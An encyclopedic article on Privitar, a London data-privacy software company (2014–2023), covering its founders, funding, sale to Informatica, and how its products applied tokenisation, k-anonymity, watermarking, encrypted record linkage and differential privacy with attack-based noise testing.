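# Privitar: a London data-privacy software company, 2014 to 2023

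## The company from its founding to its sale

Privitar was a London software company whose products let large organisations analyse personal data without exposing the people in it. Some of its software altered records before analysts saw them, and some returned slightly inexact answers to statistical queries. Jason du Preez and John Taysom founded the company in 2014, and investors put about $148 million into it over the next six years. Informatica, an American data-management company, bought it in July 2023.

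Privitar's customers were mostly regulated organisations that held a lot of sensitive data, and the first were banks. Before May 2018 it had seven customers, most of them retail and commercial banks, according to A-Team Insight's *Privitar Provides Products to Meet Data Privacy by Design Requirements of GDPR*. About three years after the launch, du Preez, the chief executive, told MoneyWeek in *Five questions for... Jason du Preez, CEO, Privitar* that health, pharmaceutical and telecommunications companies had also signed multi-year licences.

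A bank, for example, holds years of card payments that its data scientists could use to spot fraud or design a new kind of account. They do not need to know whose payments they are looking at, but deleting the names is not enough to conceal this.

### What a record gives away without a name

Suppose a bank removes the names and account numbers from a file of borrowers and gives the rest to its analysts. Here are six invented records from such a file.

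| Record | Birth year | Postcode district | Sex | Missed loan payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1958 | N16 | F | 0 |
| 2 | 1958 | SE5 | M | 2 |
| 3 | 1984 | N16 | M | 0 |
| 4 | 1984 | SE5 | F | 5 |
| 5 | 1984 | SE5 | M | 1 |
| 6 | 1958 | N16 | F | 3 |

An analyst who knows a borrower called Ruth, her age and her neighbourhood can find her record by combining these details, even though no single detail identifies anyone, since every year, district and sex occurs three times. Three records have the birth year 1984, two of those are in SE5, and of those two only record 4 is a woman's. The analyst therefore learns that Ruth has missed five loan payments. The woman in record 1 is safer, because record 6 matches hers on all three details and the analyst cannot tell whether she has missed no payments or three.

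Birth year, district and sex are quasi-identifiers, which are details that do not name a person but can single one out in combination. Real files tend to be worse than this one because they hold more details, and more precise ones. If a file gives full birth dates, for example, eighty years of dates and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations. In a district of 30,000 people, with births spread evenly over those years, the chance that none of the other 29,999 residents shares a given person's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^29,999, or about 0.60. About six residents in ten would therefore have a unique combination. A file of card payments adds shops, amounts and times, and somebody standing behind a customer in a queue may know all three.

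De-identification is the general term for changing or removing data so that records no longer point readily to particular people. Its legal effect depends on how far it goes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, data are pseudonymised if an organisation has replaced the direct identifiers but can still link the records to people using additional information held separately, such as a list that matches each account number to its substitute. Pseudonymised data are still personal data, so the law applies to them. Data are anonymous, and outside the law, only when nobody can identify the people in them by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A bank that kept a matching list for the six borrowers would hold pseudonymised data. Destroying the list would not make the data anonymous, because the analyst identified Ruth without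 it.

For a bank choosing software before the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, the distinction between pseudonymised and anonymous data determined how much work compliance would take. A bank using pseudonymised data still needed a legal ground for each analysis and had to handle customers' requests to see or erase their records, although pseudonymisation counted in the bank's favour because the regulation names it as a safeguard. Anonymous data carried none of these duties, but anonymising data usually means removing detail that analysts want. Trade coverage blurred the distinction. A-Team Insight presented Privitar's software as a way to avoid fines of up to 4% of global annual turnover and described its output as an "anonymised copy". If anyone keeps the means to reverse the substitutions, such a copy is only pseudonymised.

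Du Preez played down the deadline. He told the International Association of Privacy Professionals in 2017 that at least 70 percent of Privitar's clients were ahead of the regulation, and that the biggest driver was trust between those clients and their own customers. He had a commercial reason to say so, because a product that people buy to meet a deadline is harder to sell once the deadline has passed. But when Warburg Pincus, a New York private equity firm, invested in 2020, its managing director Cary Davis named the GDPR and its Californian counterpart first among the sources of demand.

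### The founders and their money

Du Preez grew up in Cape Town and started work in Britain as a software engineer, according to EY's 2020 profile *Jason du Preez*. His first company, m35, made software for managing financial data. He sold it in 2009 to Thomson Reuters, the news and financial information group, according to WatersTechnology's *Illuminate Sinks £3M into Secure Data Mining, Sharing Tech Startup Privitar*. He was an executive at Thomson Reuters before he started Privitar.

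Taysom came from the investing side of the same business. He joined Reuters in 1982 and set up its venture capital fund in California in 1995. The fund's first investment was Yahoo. *John Taysom*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, also records a fellowship at Harvard in 2011 and his work with lawyers, policy staff and computer scientists there on "Three is a Crowd", a project to find a new approach to online privacy. He holds American and European patents on anonymisation, according to *About John Taysom*, published by ITEGA, an association he helped to found. A mutual acquaintance introduced the two men, Lim wrote in an article for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

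Privitar was incorporated on 11 November 2014. Sources differ on whether it had two founders or three. IQ Capital's *Privitar closes successful funding round* calls Gerard Buggy, then chief technology officer of the software company First Derivatives, a co-founder, and London TechWatch (2019) lists him with the other two. A-Team Insight describes him as one of several former Thomson Reuters colleagues who joined du Preez.

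Privitar's seed round, its first sale of shares to outsiders, raised just over $1 million. Two of the investors, Tom Glocer and Sir Peter Job, also had ties to Reuters, as former chief executives. Larger rounds from venture capital firms followed, starting with a Series A.

| Announced | Round | Amount | Running total | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Seed | about $1m | $1m | Glocer, Job, David Gammon, David Cleevely, Buggy |
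| August 2016 | Early venture round | £3m (about $4m) | $5m | Illuminate Financial, IQ Capital, 24Haymarket |
| July 2017 | Series A | $16m | $21m | Partech, Salesforce Ventures, CME Ventures and earlier backers |
| June 2019 | Series B | $40m | $61m | Accel (lead), Partech, Salesforce Ventures, 24Haymarket, IQ Capital |
| April 2020 | Series C | $80m | $141m | Warburg Pincus (lead), Accel, Partech, IQ Capital, Salesforce Ventures, ABN AMRO Ventures |
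| June 2020 | Series C extension | $7m | $148m | HSBC |

The dates of the first two rounds come from Tech.eu's *Privitar*, a funding database. For the later rounds, the announcements are more reliable, and Tech.eu's dates differ from them by up to two months. The $21 million subtotal matches the figure IAPP reported in 2017. Partech's *Privitar raises $40 million Series B funding round led by Accel* (2019) and Warburg Pincus (2020) confirm the next two amounts. Privitar announced the last amount itself and said that HSBC had by then been a customer for four years.

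Published totals for Privitar's funding vary around $148 million, mostly for minor reasons. EY rounds up to $150 million. London TechWatch reported a total of $63.46 million after the Series B, about $2 million more than the sum of the announced rounds, so a small investment may have gone unannounced. Tech.eu gives €125 million, and StateUp (2021), a research firm that follows public-sector technology, gives £113 million. Both seem to leave out HSBC's $7 million, since their Series C figures, €71 million and £65 million, each convert to about $80 million at the exchange rates of the time.

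Privitar planned to spend the Series C on developing its software, expanding abroad, and hiring in sales, services and product development. In the announcement, it said that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its running contracts, had more than tripled in a year, but it gave no revenue figure. In the same year, its staff had grown 80 percent to more than 140, and it had opened offices in Austin, Boston, Singapore and Warsaw. By November 2020 the company employed over 200 people, according to SPEEDA Edge, a market research service. Investors had valued it that year at about $400 million.

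### From privacy engineering to access management

Privitar's description of what it sold changed several times. In 2017 du Preez called it "privacy engineering", a term he credited to the American standards institute NIST. He meant technical controls that reduce the risk to people in the data, as distinct from the work of the many vendors who assessed risks and wrote compliance policies. The company then had two products. Publisher produced masked copies of datasets, and Lens answered statistical queries without releasing the underlying records.

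By 2020 Privitar had replaced the two names in its publicity with a single "data privacy platform", and du Preez was talking about scale. A large bank may have thousands of datasets and thousands of people who want to use them. Masking one file is a finite technical task, but somebody also has to decide who may have the file, for what purpose and in what form, and then decide again for each new request, preferably in the same way. Privitar's pitch was to write these decisions down once as policies and let the software apply them. Lim's article described an interface that let staff without technical training do this across a whole organisation. According to both the article and the Series C announcement, analysts would get their data sooner.

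That is already close to what the company later called data provisioning, which meant getting data to the people who ask for it in the form that the rules allow. A policy engine can apply rules consistently, but a company operating in forty countries also has to know each country's rules and keep up with changes. In July 2022 Privitar bought Kormoon, a British company with a repository of data privacy rules for 46 jurisdictions. SPEEDA Edge reported that Privitar considered the repository a "strategic asset" that would have taken years to build, and meant to use it to automate policies on its own platform. Privitar planned to offer Kormoon's rules to its users by the end of that year.

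By the time of the sale the label had changed again, to data access management, meaning software that decides and enforces who in an organisation may see which data, and in what form. *Informatica Acquires Privitar*, a deal summary by Mergr, describes Privitar's "modern data provisioning solution" as building privacy and access controls into data operations. The announcement by Informatica (2023) uses the same sentence, except that the solution is now for "data access management".

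Informatica's reasons for buying Privitar show that the relabelling had some substance. Informatica already sold data masking and tools to find and classify sensitive data, so it largely had the capability on which Privitar was founded. A spokesman told SiliconANGLE's *Informatica acquires Privitar to strengthen privacy controls* (2023) that Privitar would add finer control over access and over how policies take effect. The category Privitar had moved into was not enormous. Constellation Research's *Informatica to acquire Privitar, a data access management company* (2023) cited a forecast from the research firm IDC of $952 million a year by 2027, with growth of 7 percent a year. At that rate, the market in 2023 would have been a little over $700 million for all vendors together.

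### The sale and its price

Informatica announced its purchase of Privitar on 14 June 2023 and did not disclose the terms. With its second-quarter results, Informatica (2023) said that the purchase had closed on 12 July and that it expected no material effect on its 2023 revenue or earnings. It planned to keep Privitar as a separate product for the time being. By the autumn, management expected to finish building Privitar's technology into Informatica's cloud platform by the end of March 2024 (*INFA Q3 2023 Earnings Call*, 2023). Salesforce, whose venture arm had backed Privitar since 2017, later bought Informatica for $8 billion.

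The best evidence of the price is in Informatica's cash flow statement for the third quarter of 2023, where Informatica (2023) reported $12.476 million for "Business acquisition, net of cash acquired". The line does not name Privitar, but Privitar is the purchase Informatica reported completing in that quarter. The figure for the first nine months of the year is the same, so Informatica spent no cash on acquisitions before July. Informatica's goodwill, the balance-sheet item that records what a buyer pays above the value of identifiable assets, rose by only $3.6 million between December and September. That is consistent with a small purchase, but it is weak evidence because exchange rates also affect goodwill.

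That $12.476 million is therefore probably the cash Informatica paid for Privitar, minus the cash Privitar held. The full price could have been higher, because the figure excludes any payment in shares or other non-cash form. It would also have been higher if Privitar had held a lot of cash. With $20 million in Privitar's accounts at closing, for example, Informatica would have paid Privitar's shareholders about $32 million and reported the same figure.

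Even so, Privitar's cash in the bank cannot explain the gap between the sale price and the 2020 valuation. SiliconANGLE put that valuation at $400 million, and IAPP's *Enterprise data sharing tool developer buys UK data access control startup* (2023), citing TechCrunch, put it at more than $400 million. If Privitar had kept all the money it raised from investors, the cash price would have been about $160 million, or 40 percent of SiliconANGLE's figure. The company had employed 200 people for years, so it had surely spent most of that money. Unless Informatica also made a large payment in some other form, those who invested in 2020 sold at a heavy loss.

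SiliconANGLE noted that falling technology shares had made start-ups cheaper over the previous year, but Privitar's own sales probably mattered more. Endole's *Privitar Limited*, which draws on the British companies register, gives the company's turnover for 2024 as £2.84 million, a fall of £378,000, so turnover in 2023, the year of the sale, was about £3.2 million. That is roughly $4 million, around a hundredth of the 2020 valuation of $400 million and a quarter of one percent of the revenue Informatica expected for 2023. At the end of 2023, Privitar Limited's liabilities exceeded its assets by about £3.3 million. These accounts cover one British company, which Informatica owned for almost half of 2023, and other Privitar or Informatica companies may have held some contracts, but sales would have had to be many times larger to justify the 2020 valuation.

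Judging by Endole's figures, Privitar had 105 employees in 2023 and 30 in 2024, compared with 200 in late 2020. The 2020 count appears to be worldwide, so the drop to 105 may be partly because Endole's figures exclude staff employed by foreign subsidiaries. Redundancies or transfers to Informatica's own payroll could explain the drop to 30. Informatica announced in November 2023 that it would cut about 545 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, but did not say how many of those jobs had come from Privitar.

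## How the software masked and linked records

Publisher read a table with one row for each customer or payment and wrote a protected copy for analysts. Privitar described the design in a family of patents, *Computer-implemented privacy engineering system and method* (2020), which also covers Lens and SecureLink, a system for joining records from several organisations. The European Patent Office granted the patent of that title (2021) on 8 December 2021. The first American patent followed on 11 July 2023, the day before Informatica completed its purchase of Privitar. A second American patent, number 12,632,597, is dated 19 May 2026 and is still in Privitar's name. Its inventors are Mcfall, Cabot and colleagues (2026), including du Preez.

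By 2023 these functions were part of Privitar's single platform, and Informatica's *User Guide Privitar Data Privacy Platform, version 4.6.1* (2023) explains how customers used them.

### Preparing a copy

Suppose the bank's file on the six borrowers from the first section also holds their names and account numbers, and analysts need to know only whether each borrower has missed any payments, not how many they have missed.

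The first step is to find the sensitive columns, and the patent describes an automatic scan for them. In the 2023 platform, a user lists the columns and assigns a rule to each, and the platform will not process the file until every column has a rule. A user therefore cannot release a column by overlooking it, although one of the rules leaves values unchanged.

The bank might blank out the names, replace the account numbers with tokens and leave the yes-or-no column unchanged. That leaves birth year, district and sex, the quasi-identifiers through which the analyst found Ruth. The platform coarsens these after applying the other rules. The anonymisation guide from ASEAN (2025), the association of Southeast Asian governments, recommends the same order, followed by a calculation of the remaining risk.

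### Tokens and who can reverse them

A token is a substitute value for an identifier. For example, Ruth's account number, 40718263, might be replaced with the token 95520471. The user decides whether an account number always gets the same token or gets a new one each time it appears. Using the same token lets analysts join the table of borrowers to a table of card payments and follow one customer through both, which they can't do if the token changes each time.

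The platform groups the copies made for one purpose into a "Protected Data Domain" and keeps tokens consistent only within each domain. A fraud team and an outside marketing agency would hold different tokens for Ruth, so they could not combine their files by matching tokens.

Recipients of masked files might still match a person's records through other columns. Privitar's white paper *Managing the Lifecycle of Sensitive Data* says that the domains "prohibit linkage between them", but the paper's own example contradicts this. The example replaces the names and identity numbers of five invented wealthy customers and rounds their net worth to the nearest million, but leaves four of the five birth dates unchanged. Anyone who knows that the customer Irene Hill was born on 15 August 1969 can find her rounded net worth, and two recipients of such files could match their rows by birth date.

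For random tokens, the platform keeps a lookup table, called a token vault, for each domain. The vault sits on the customer's own computing cluster or in a separate database. A user can reverse a token only if the bank has made the rule reversible and given that user permission. Closing the domain destroys the vault, and after that nobody can look up the tokens in the copy. The bank can also delete one person's entry to answer an erasure request, but according to the user guide, this may not be enough if the file contains quasi-identifiers.

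In December 2021 Privitar added NOVLT, a method of creating tokens without a vault. According to the press release in My TechDecisions' *Privitar Supports Broader Use and Sharing of Data Across Borders* (2021), it encrypts each original value while preserving its format. Offices in different countries can then produce matching tokens without sharing a lookup table. Because this method depends on keeping the key secret, Privitar kept the main secret in a key-management system and a second random value in the platform's own database, so that a thief would need both to reverse the tokens.

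### k-anonymity and how it fails

Tokens don't hide quasi-identifiers. A-Team Insight reported that Publisher relied on k-anonymity for those, which requires every record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. In the bank's original file, only records 1 and 6 match on all three details. Keeping any two of the details still leaves every group smaller than three, so the bank can keep only one in full if it wants to reach k = 3. The copy below keeps birth year.

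| Token | Birth year | District | Sex | Missed a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71930582 | 1958 | London | any | no |
| 28846017 | 1958 | London | any | yes |
| 46295130 | 1958 | London | any | yes |
| 60412975 | 1984 | London | any | no |
| 95520471 | 1984 | London | any | yes |
| 13078864 | 1984 | London | any | yes |

An analyst who knows everything about Ruth except her payment history can only narrow the search to the last three rows. Two of those three borrowers have missed a payment, the same proportion as among all six, so the analyst has learned nothing about her in particular.

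If the bank keeps district instead, the file again splits into two groups of three and satisfies k = 3. These are the rows for SE5, where Ruth lives.

| Token | Birth year | District | Sex | Missed a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28846017 | any | SE5 | any | yes |
| 95520471 | any | SE5 | any | yes |
| 13078864 | any | SE5 | any | yes |

The analyst cannot tell which row is Ruth's but still learns that she has missed a payment, because all three borrowers have. The usual remedy is l-diversity, which in its simplest form requires at least l different sensitive values in every group. Privitar's platform applied a test of this kind when a user marked a column as sensitive. With l = 2, the copy that keeps birth year passes and the copy that keeps district fails. But a group can pass even when its values are close together. If its members have missed four, five and six payments, the values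 are all different, yet all three people are plainly bad borrowers.

The platform offered two ways to coarsen data. With manual coarsening, the user set the width of the bands, and the platform could drop any rows whose group was still too small. With k = 3 and no coarsening, it would have dropped all six rows of the bank's file. Automatic coarsening kept every row. For a numeric column, it started with one band covering all the values and split it repeatedly, stopping before any band held fewer than k records. Users could prioritize up to two columns whose detail mattered most to the analysis.

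The platform could enforce k-anonymity only on complete batches, because checking group sizes requires the whole file. It could not enforce it on live streams or on records that another program sent for immediate masking. In those cases, customers could still mask values, replace them with tokens or round them to fixed bands, but they had no guarantee about how many people shared a row's details.

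### Tracing a leaked copy

Privitar's software could add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies which release a file came from, so that a bank giving data to several recipients could trace a leaked copy to its release. Its patent application, *Digital Watermarking Without Significant Information Loss in Anonymized Datasets* (2023), describes how to hide a number in the choice of tokens. Suppose the possible tokens run from EMPLOYEE-000000 to EMPLOYEE-999999 and the number for a release is 14. The software lists the tokens in order and never issues one whose position in the list is a multiple of 14. Skipping these tokens doesn't affect analysis because the tokens carry no meaning.

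The software reads the number back by counting, for each candidate from 10 to 99, how many tokens in the leaked file sit at multiples of it. The smallest candidate with a count of zero is the watermark. The file needs many rows because, in a small one, a wrong candidate can have a count of zero by chance. With 100 distinct tokens, the chance that none falls on a multiple of 99 is (98/99)^100, or about 36 percent. With 1,000 it is about 0.004 percent. Two digits can distinguish only 90 releases, and longer numbers need more tokens. Informatica's rule of thumb is 15,000 rows.

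The bank then looks up the release and finds its purpose, its approver and its intended recipient. StateUp praised the watermark because, without it, recipients of the same data can plausibly blame one another. That benefit depends on giving each recipient a separate release, since the watermark on a shared release identifies only the group that received it.

According to the patent application, a leaker would have to distort the file heavily to destroy the watermark. This is true of deleting or adding rows, because the pattern runs through the whole file. But a leaker could also remove the pattern by swapping every token for a new one. The joins would still work, and the data would be as useful as before.

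The application describes further patterns as a precaution. One omits rows whose hash, a number computed from the row's entire contents, falls in a chosen range. Another adjusts the last few binary digits of figures such as salaries. Replacing the tokens would change every hash and erase the first pattern, and rounding salaries to the nearest hundred would erase the second. The watermark is better evidence against a careless recipient than against one who knows how it works. In the 2023 version, NOVLT tokens did not carry the watermark, despite the promise in the press release that they would.

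### Joining records from several organisations

Consistent tokens let a bank join its own tables. SecureLink extended this to organisations that are not allowed to reveal their customers to each other. For example, three banks might each hold some of the same borrowers' debts, and a research body might want to study each borrower's total. The banks are the contributors, the research body is the recipient, and an intermediary server sits between them.

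| Party | What it sends | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Encrypted identifiers, with the rest of each record masked | Its own customers |
| Intermediary | The same identifiers, scrambled again with its own secret | Encrypted identifiers |
| Recipient | Nothing | Tokens and masked records |

The scheme relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted values without decrypting them. The white paper does not name a cipher, but such a protocol could work as follows with ElGamal, a standard one. The recipient chooses a secret x and publishes two numbers, g and h = gˣ. A bank converts a customer's national insurance number into a suitable number m, picks a fresh random r, and sends the pair (gʳ, m·hʳ). The intermediary raises both parts to its own secret power b, which gives (gʳᵇ, mᵇ·hʳᵇ). The recipient uses x to calculate hʳᵇ from the first part, then divides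 the second part by it to get mᵇ.

The result, mᵇ, does not depend on the random r, so records of the same person from different banks all produce the same value, which the recipient can turn into a token. The intermediary cannot recover m because it does not know x. The recipient does not know b, so it cannot test a guess at somebody's number.

The protection depends on keeping the two secrets apart. If the recipient learned b, it could calculate mᵇ for every possible national insurance number and identify everyone in the file. In Informatica's guide, only the intermediary holds the equivalent secret. The guide also describes an optional server called the Unveiler, which processes SecureLink tokens for users with a special permission. If the name is accurate, an organisation that installed it could recover the original identifiers.

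Privitar went further in its white paper, claiming "no risk of re-identifying individuals in the combined dataset". The cryptography does not support that claim, because it protects only the identifier. A joined record contains details from every contributor, so it has more quasi-identifiers than any one of them held. The recipient's part of SecureLink could not enforce k-anonymity either, because it ran through the service that masked records on request. To enforce it, the recipient would have had to process the joined table again as a batch.

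### Why useful rows identify people

In 2017 IAPP's *Privacy tech startup seals $16M in funding for data analytics products* quoted du Preez as saying that people often call data anonymised when they have dealt only with the basic identifiers. In the standard counterexample, from twenty years earlier, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, used three facts about the governor of Massachusetts to identify him in an anonymised database, as IT for Change's *Has India's Privacy Bill Considered the Dangers of Unrestricted Processing of 'Anonymised' Data?* recounts.

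Banks' payment data are hard to protect even after names and account numbers are removed. In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of such card records for 1.1 million people. Knowing the shop and the day for four purchases was enough to single out 90 percent of them. Making the places, dates and prices less precise helped only a little. The study did not measure how many people an attacker could name, and an attacker would first have to learn of the four purchases.

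Ali Farzanehfar, Florimond Houssiau and de Montjoye found that the risk of re-identifying people from mobile phone locations falls only slowly as the dataset grows. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), they estimated that four known places and times would still single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million. They were testing an argument made by critics of earlier findings, that people are safer in larger datasets because more of them look alike.

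Consistent tokens make this kind of identification possible because they link a customer's separate payments into one history. Fraud analysts need that history, which a bank would lose if it gave every payment a new token. If four purchases single out nine people in ten, applying k-anonymity to whole histories would also remove most of the detail the analysts want. A bank that needs detailed payment histories therefore has to use pseudonymised data and control who can use them and where. *Introduction to Anonymisation* (2021), which Privitar wrote with the law firm Bristows, covers such "environmental controls" in the same chapter as k-anonymity for big data.

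## How Lens chose the noise to add to statistics

An office of 40 people publishes two salary totals. All 40 together earn £1,812,000, and the 39 who work full time earn £1,762,000. In what is called a differencing attack, anyone who knows who the part-timer is can subtract the second total from the first and learn that she earns £50,000. Publishers of statistics often suppress figures about small groups, but that does not help here because both groups are large.

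Updating a single figure can expose someone in the same way. *Method or System for Querying a Sensitive Dataset*, a Privitar patent application (Cabot, Guinamard and colleagues, 2022), describes a company whose average salary rises from $56,000 to $58,270 in the quarter when one salesman joins. If the company had ten employees before, the salesman earns $80,970.

The application describes Lens, which gave analysts totals, counts and averages with random noise added, instead of Publisher's masked records. To choose the amount of noise, Lens ran its own attacks on the statistics and looked for a noise level at which the attacks failed.

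### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a program M that calculates a statistic and adds noise to it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

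Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. At epsilon 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a result that had a 10 percent chance without the part-timer's data has at most a 27 percent chance with it. A smaller epsilon tightens this limit and requires more noise. The limit holds whatever an attacker knows and whatever method they use.

The usual way to achieve ε-differential privacy is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise drawn from a distribution whose density falls off as e^(−|x|/b). The scale b equals the sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that adding or removing one person can change the true answer. That change alters the density at any given result by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/b), which equals e^ε.

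If the office caps salaries at £100,000 and uses epsilon 1 for each total, the Laplace noise added to each total has a scale of £100,000. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about £141,000. The difference between the totals includes the noise from both, with a combined standard deviation of £200,000, so the attacker learns very little about a salary that must lie between zero and £100,000. At epsilon 10 the combined standard deviation falls to £20,000, and the attacker can tell a low salary from a high one.

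Epsilons add up when a person's data goes into several statistics. The full-timers are in both totals, so if each total has an epsilon of 1, their combined epsilon is 2. The part-timer is in only one total, so their epsilon is 1.

Somebody also has to choose the cap, and setting it to the highest salary in the data would reveal that salary. Lens therefore showed the customer the current range, asked for the widest range that could ever occur, and warned that the answer would be public. In the application's example, employees' average working days run from 3.5 to 11.5 hours, and the customer enters 2 and 12. If a value of 13 appears later, Lens can drop it or treat it as 12.

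### A fixed list of statistics

Before May 2018, A-Team Insight described Lens as an interface through which analysts could query sensitive data, with noise in the answers and behavioural analytics to flag problems. The later patent application describes a different arrangement, in which the data holder, such as a hospital or a card company, lists the statistics it wants in advance. Lens calculates and tests them, recommends a noise level and reports on the likely effects. If the holder approves, Lens puts the noisy figures in a separate database for dashboards and other programs to use. Because the list is fixed, Lens can test all the statistics before anyone outside sees the results.

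It is unclear how many customers used Lens. A-Team Insight did not say how many of Privitar's early customers had bought it. The application gives examples of uses, including a card company's spending comparisons and a census, but does not name any customers.

### How Canary attacked the statistics

The testing system had three parts, called Canary, Eagle and Abe. Canary ran the attacks. It first wrote the statistics as equations, Av = d, where v lists the unknown salaries and d lists the published totals. Each row of A represents one total, with a 1 for every person included in it and a 0 for everyone else. The office's two rows differ only in the part-timer's entry, so subtracting one equation from the other gives her salary.

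A quick scanner found such pairs by sorting the totals by group size and comparing those whose sizes differed by one. If the totals had no noise, it then removed the exposed person from the other equations and scanned again, because knowing one person's salary can reveal another's.

Other attacks need more than two totals. Suppose Asha and Ben together earn £90,000, Asha and Cara £100,000, and Ben and Cara £110,000. The scanner finds nothing because all three groups are the same size. But adding the first two totals, subtracting the third and halving the result gives Asha's salary, £40,000. Canary found combinations like this using A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A. If a person's diagonal entry in A⁺A is 1, the totals determine that person's salary exactly, and the matching row of A⁺ contains the number to multiply each total by before adding the results.

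The recipe also determines how accurate the attack is once noise is added. With the same epsilon for every total, the error in the attacker's guess has a standard deviation of √2 · |a| · sensitivity/ε, where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the recipe. For the office, the weights are 1 and −1, which gives £200,000 at epsilon 1. For Asha, they are ½, ½ and −½, which gives £122,000, so the more complicated attack is more accurate and takes more noise to stop.

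Counts of people in categories take a little more work. The application's example is a row from a table of drug use by age. The row covers three people, numbered 4, 9 and 19.

| Age | Never | Rarely | Frequently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Canary gives each person three unknowns, one for each category, which must be 0 or 1 and must add up to 1. Each cell then becomes an equation:

- v₄,never + v₉,never + v₁₉,never = 1
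- v₄,rarely + v₉,rarely + v₁₉,rarely = 2
- v₄,frequently + v₉,frequently + v₁₉,frequently = 0

The last equation shows that none of the three uses drugs frequently. Three solutions remain, because any of the three could be the one who never uses drugs. If the attacker knows from another source that person 4 never uses them, the other two must be rare users. Canary could include such background knowledge as extra equations if the customer specified it.

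The application's main claim concerns related secrets. In its example, Alice is the only woman in a payments table and has paid by both Apple Pay and Mastercard. The published total for women, 240, reveals her overall spending but neither of the two amounts, so a system that treated them as separate unknowns would miss the disclosure. Canary therefore added her overall spending, the sum of the two amounts, as another secret and tested whether the statistics revealed it too.

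### How Abe settled on an epsilon

After noise is added, an attack can produce only a guess, so Lens needed a rule for when an attack counted as successful. In one of the application's examples, an attack succeeds if it is right more than 80 percent of the time and that rate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the attacker could have achieved by guessing without the statistics. For a salary, "right" might mean within 10 percent of the true figure. Customers could change all these numbers.

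Lens reported attacks on whole datasets against a similar baseline. Cabot and colleagues give an example in which noise cuts the share of records an attacker can reconstruct from 90 percent to 52 percent, when always guessing "female" would be right about half the time. These figures illustrate what a report could show and did not come from a test of Lens.

Eagle checked whether the statistics were still useful after noise was added. It listed conclusions an analyst might draw from the exact figures, such as which group had the highest value, whether pay rose with age, or whether spending had grown every year. It then checked whether the noisy figures supported the same conclusions. To avoid fragile conclusions, it recorded a highest value only if the second-highest was clearly lower. Customers could add their own conclusions.

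Abe combined the two. For each epsilon in a list of candidates, it could add noise many times and count how often Canary's attacks succeeded. The application suggests 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 as candidates. For some attacks, Abe could use a formula instead of repeated trials. The table applies those candidates to the office's two totals, with the £100,000 cap. Its last column gives the chance that an attacker who knows a salary is either zero or £100,000 guesses correctly.

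| Epsilon for each total | Standard deviation of the difference | Guess within 10% of £50,000 | Zero or £100,000 guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £200,000 | 2.5% | 62% |
| 5 | £40,000 | 12% | 91% |
| 10 | £20,000 | 24% | 98.8% |
| 20 | £10,000 | 45% | 99.99% |
| 50 | £4,000 | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | £2,000 | 98% | nearly 100% |

Under the 80 percent rule, Abe would choose an epsilon of 20, the highest in the list at which the attack fails. The noise in each total would be about £7,000, or 0.4 percent of the office's pay, compared with 8 percent at epsilon 1. Yet at epsilon 20 an attacker can almost always tell the lowest possible salary from the highest. The application offers telling them apart as an alternative test, and a customer who allowed an attacker to succeed at it no more than 65 percent of the time would have to choose epsilon 1.

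Abe could also find the lowest epsilon at which Eagle's conclusions still held. If that was 20 or less, the office could publish. If it was 50, no setting would both stop the attacks and preserve the conclusions, and Abe would report this. The customer could then ask for fewer breakdowns, wider age bands or less frequent releases.

Claim 53 of the patent, which deals with averages, seems to get the rule backwards. It sets epsilon at "the lowest epsilon that stops all the attacks", but any lower epsilon adds more noise and stops them too, so there is no lowest one. The patent's description repeatedly says that Abe looks for the highest epsilon that defeats every attack. The word "lowest" may come from the method described there, in which each person at risk has a maximum safe epsilon and Abe takes the smallest of these. If the maximums are 12, 20 and 35, Abe chooses 12, the highest value that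 protects everyone.

### Several releases about the same people

Noise averages out over repeated releases. If the office publishes its two totals every year for twelve years and the part-timer's pay stays the same, an attacker can average the twelve guesses, which divides the error by √12, or about 3.5. Lens could treat each release separately, but Cabot and colleagues considered it safer to plan the noise across all the releases. The customer specified which statistics it would publish, how often, and how long a person would stay in the data. Abe then aimed to add roughly the same noise to every release, enough to protect against an attack that combined them all, and checked the calculation again each time the data changed.

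To defeat the averaged attack, each of the twelve releases needs about 3.5 times as much noise, so an epsilon that was safe at 20 for one release has to fall to 5.8. The epsilons still add up, and after twelve years the part-timer's total is 69. Keeping the total at 20 would mean using an epsilon of 1.7 each year. By setting the noise according to the attack, Lens could therefore allow a much weaker overall guarantee than it gave for a single release.

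If Canary could expose nobody in the first release, Abe would not need to add much noise at first, but might need to add a lot later if somebody moved or left and became exposed. Canary could therefore add to its equations an invented person whom a differencing attack would expose, so that Abe chose a suitable noise level from the start.

### Whether testing is a sound way to choose

Privitar argued that testing was needed because epsilon by itself means little to the person who has to choose it. A hospital given an epsilon of 0.5 cannot tell whether anyone could learn a patient's diagnosis. A test result showing that an attacker could guess one salary in four is easier to act on. Cabot and colleagues add that differential privacy assumes the worst case and can therefore be "impractically pessimistic" about the risk.

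Ashena, Dell'Aglio and Bernstein (2021), in *Understanding ε for Differential Privacy in Differencing Attack Scenarios*, also set epsilon by the success rate of an attack. Their attacker uses two counts to find out whether Alice, the only English-speaking woman among a television company's Austrian viewers, watches a conservative news channel. They found that epsilons chosen by some earlier methods did not give adequate protection against this attacker, so an epsilon that stops one attack may not stop another. Two of the methods they compared had also started from differencing attacks, but with different assumptions about what the attacker knew and wanted.

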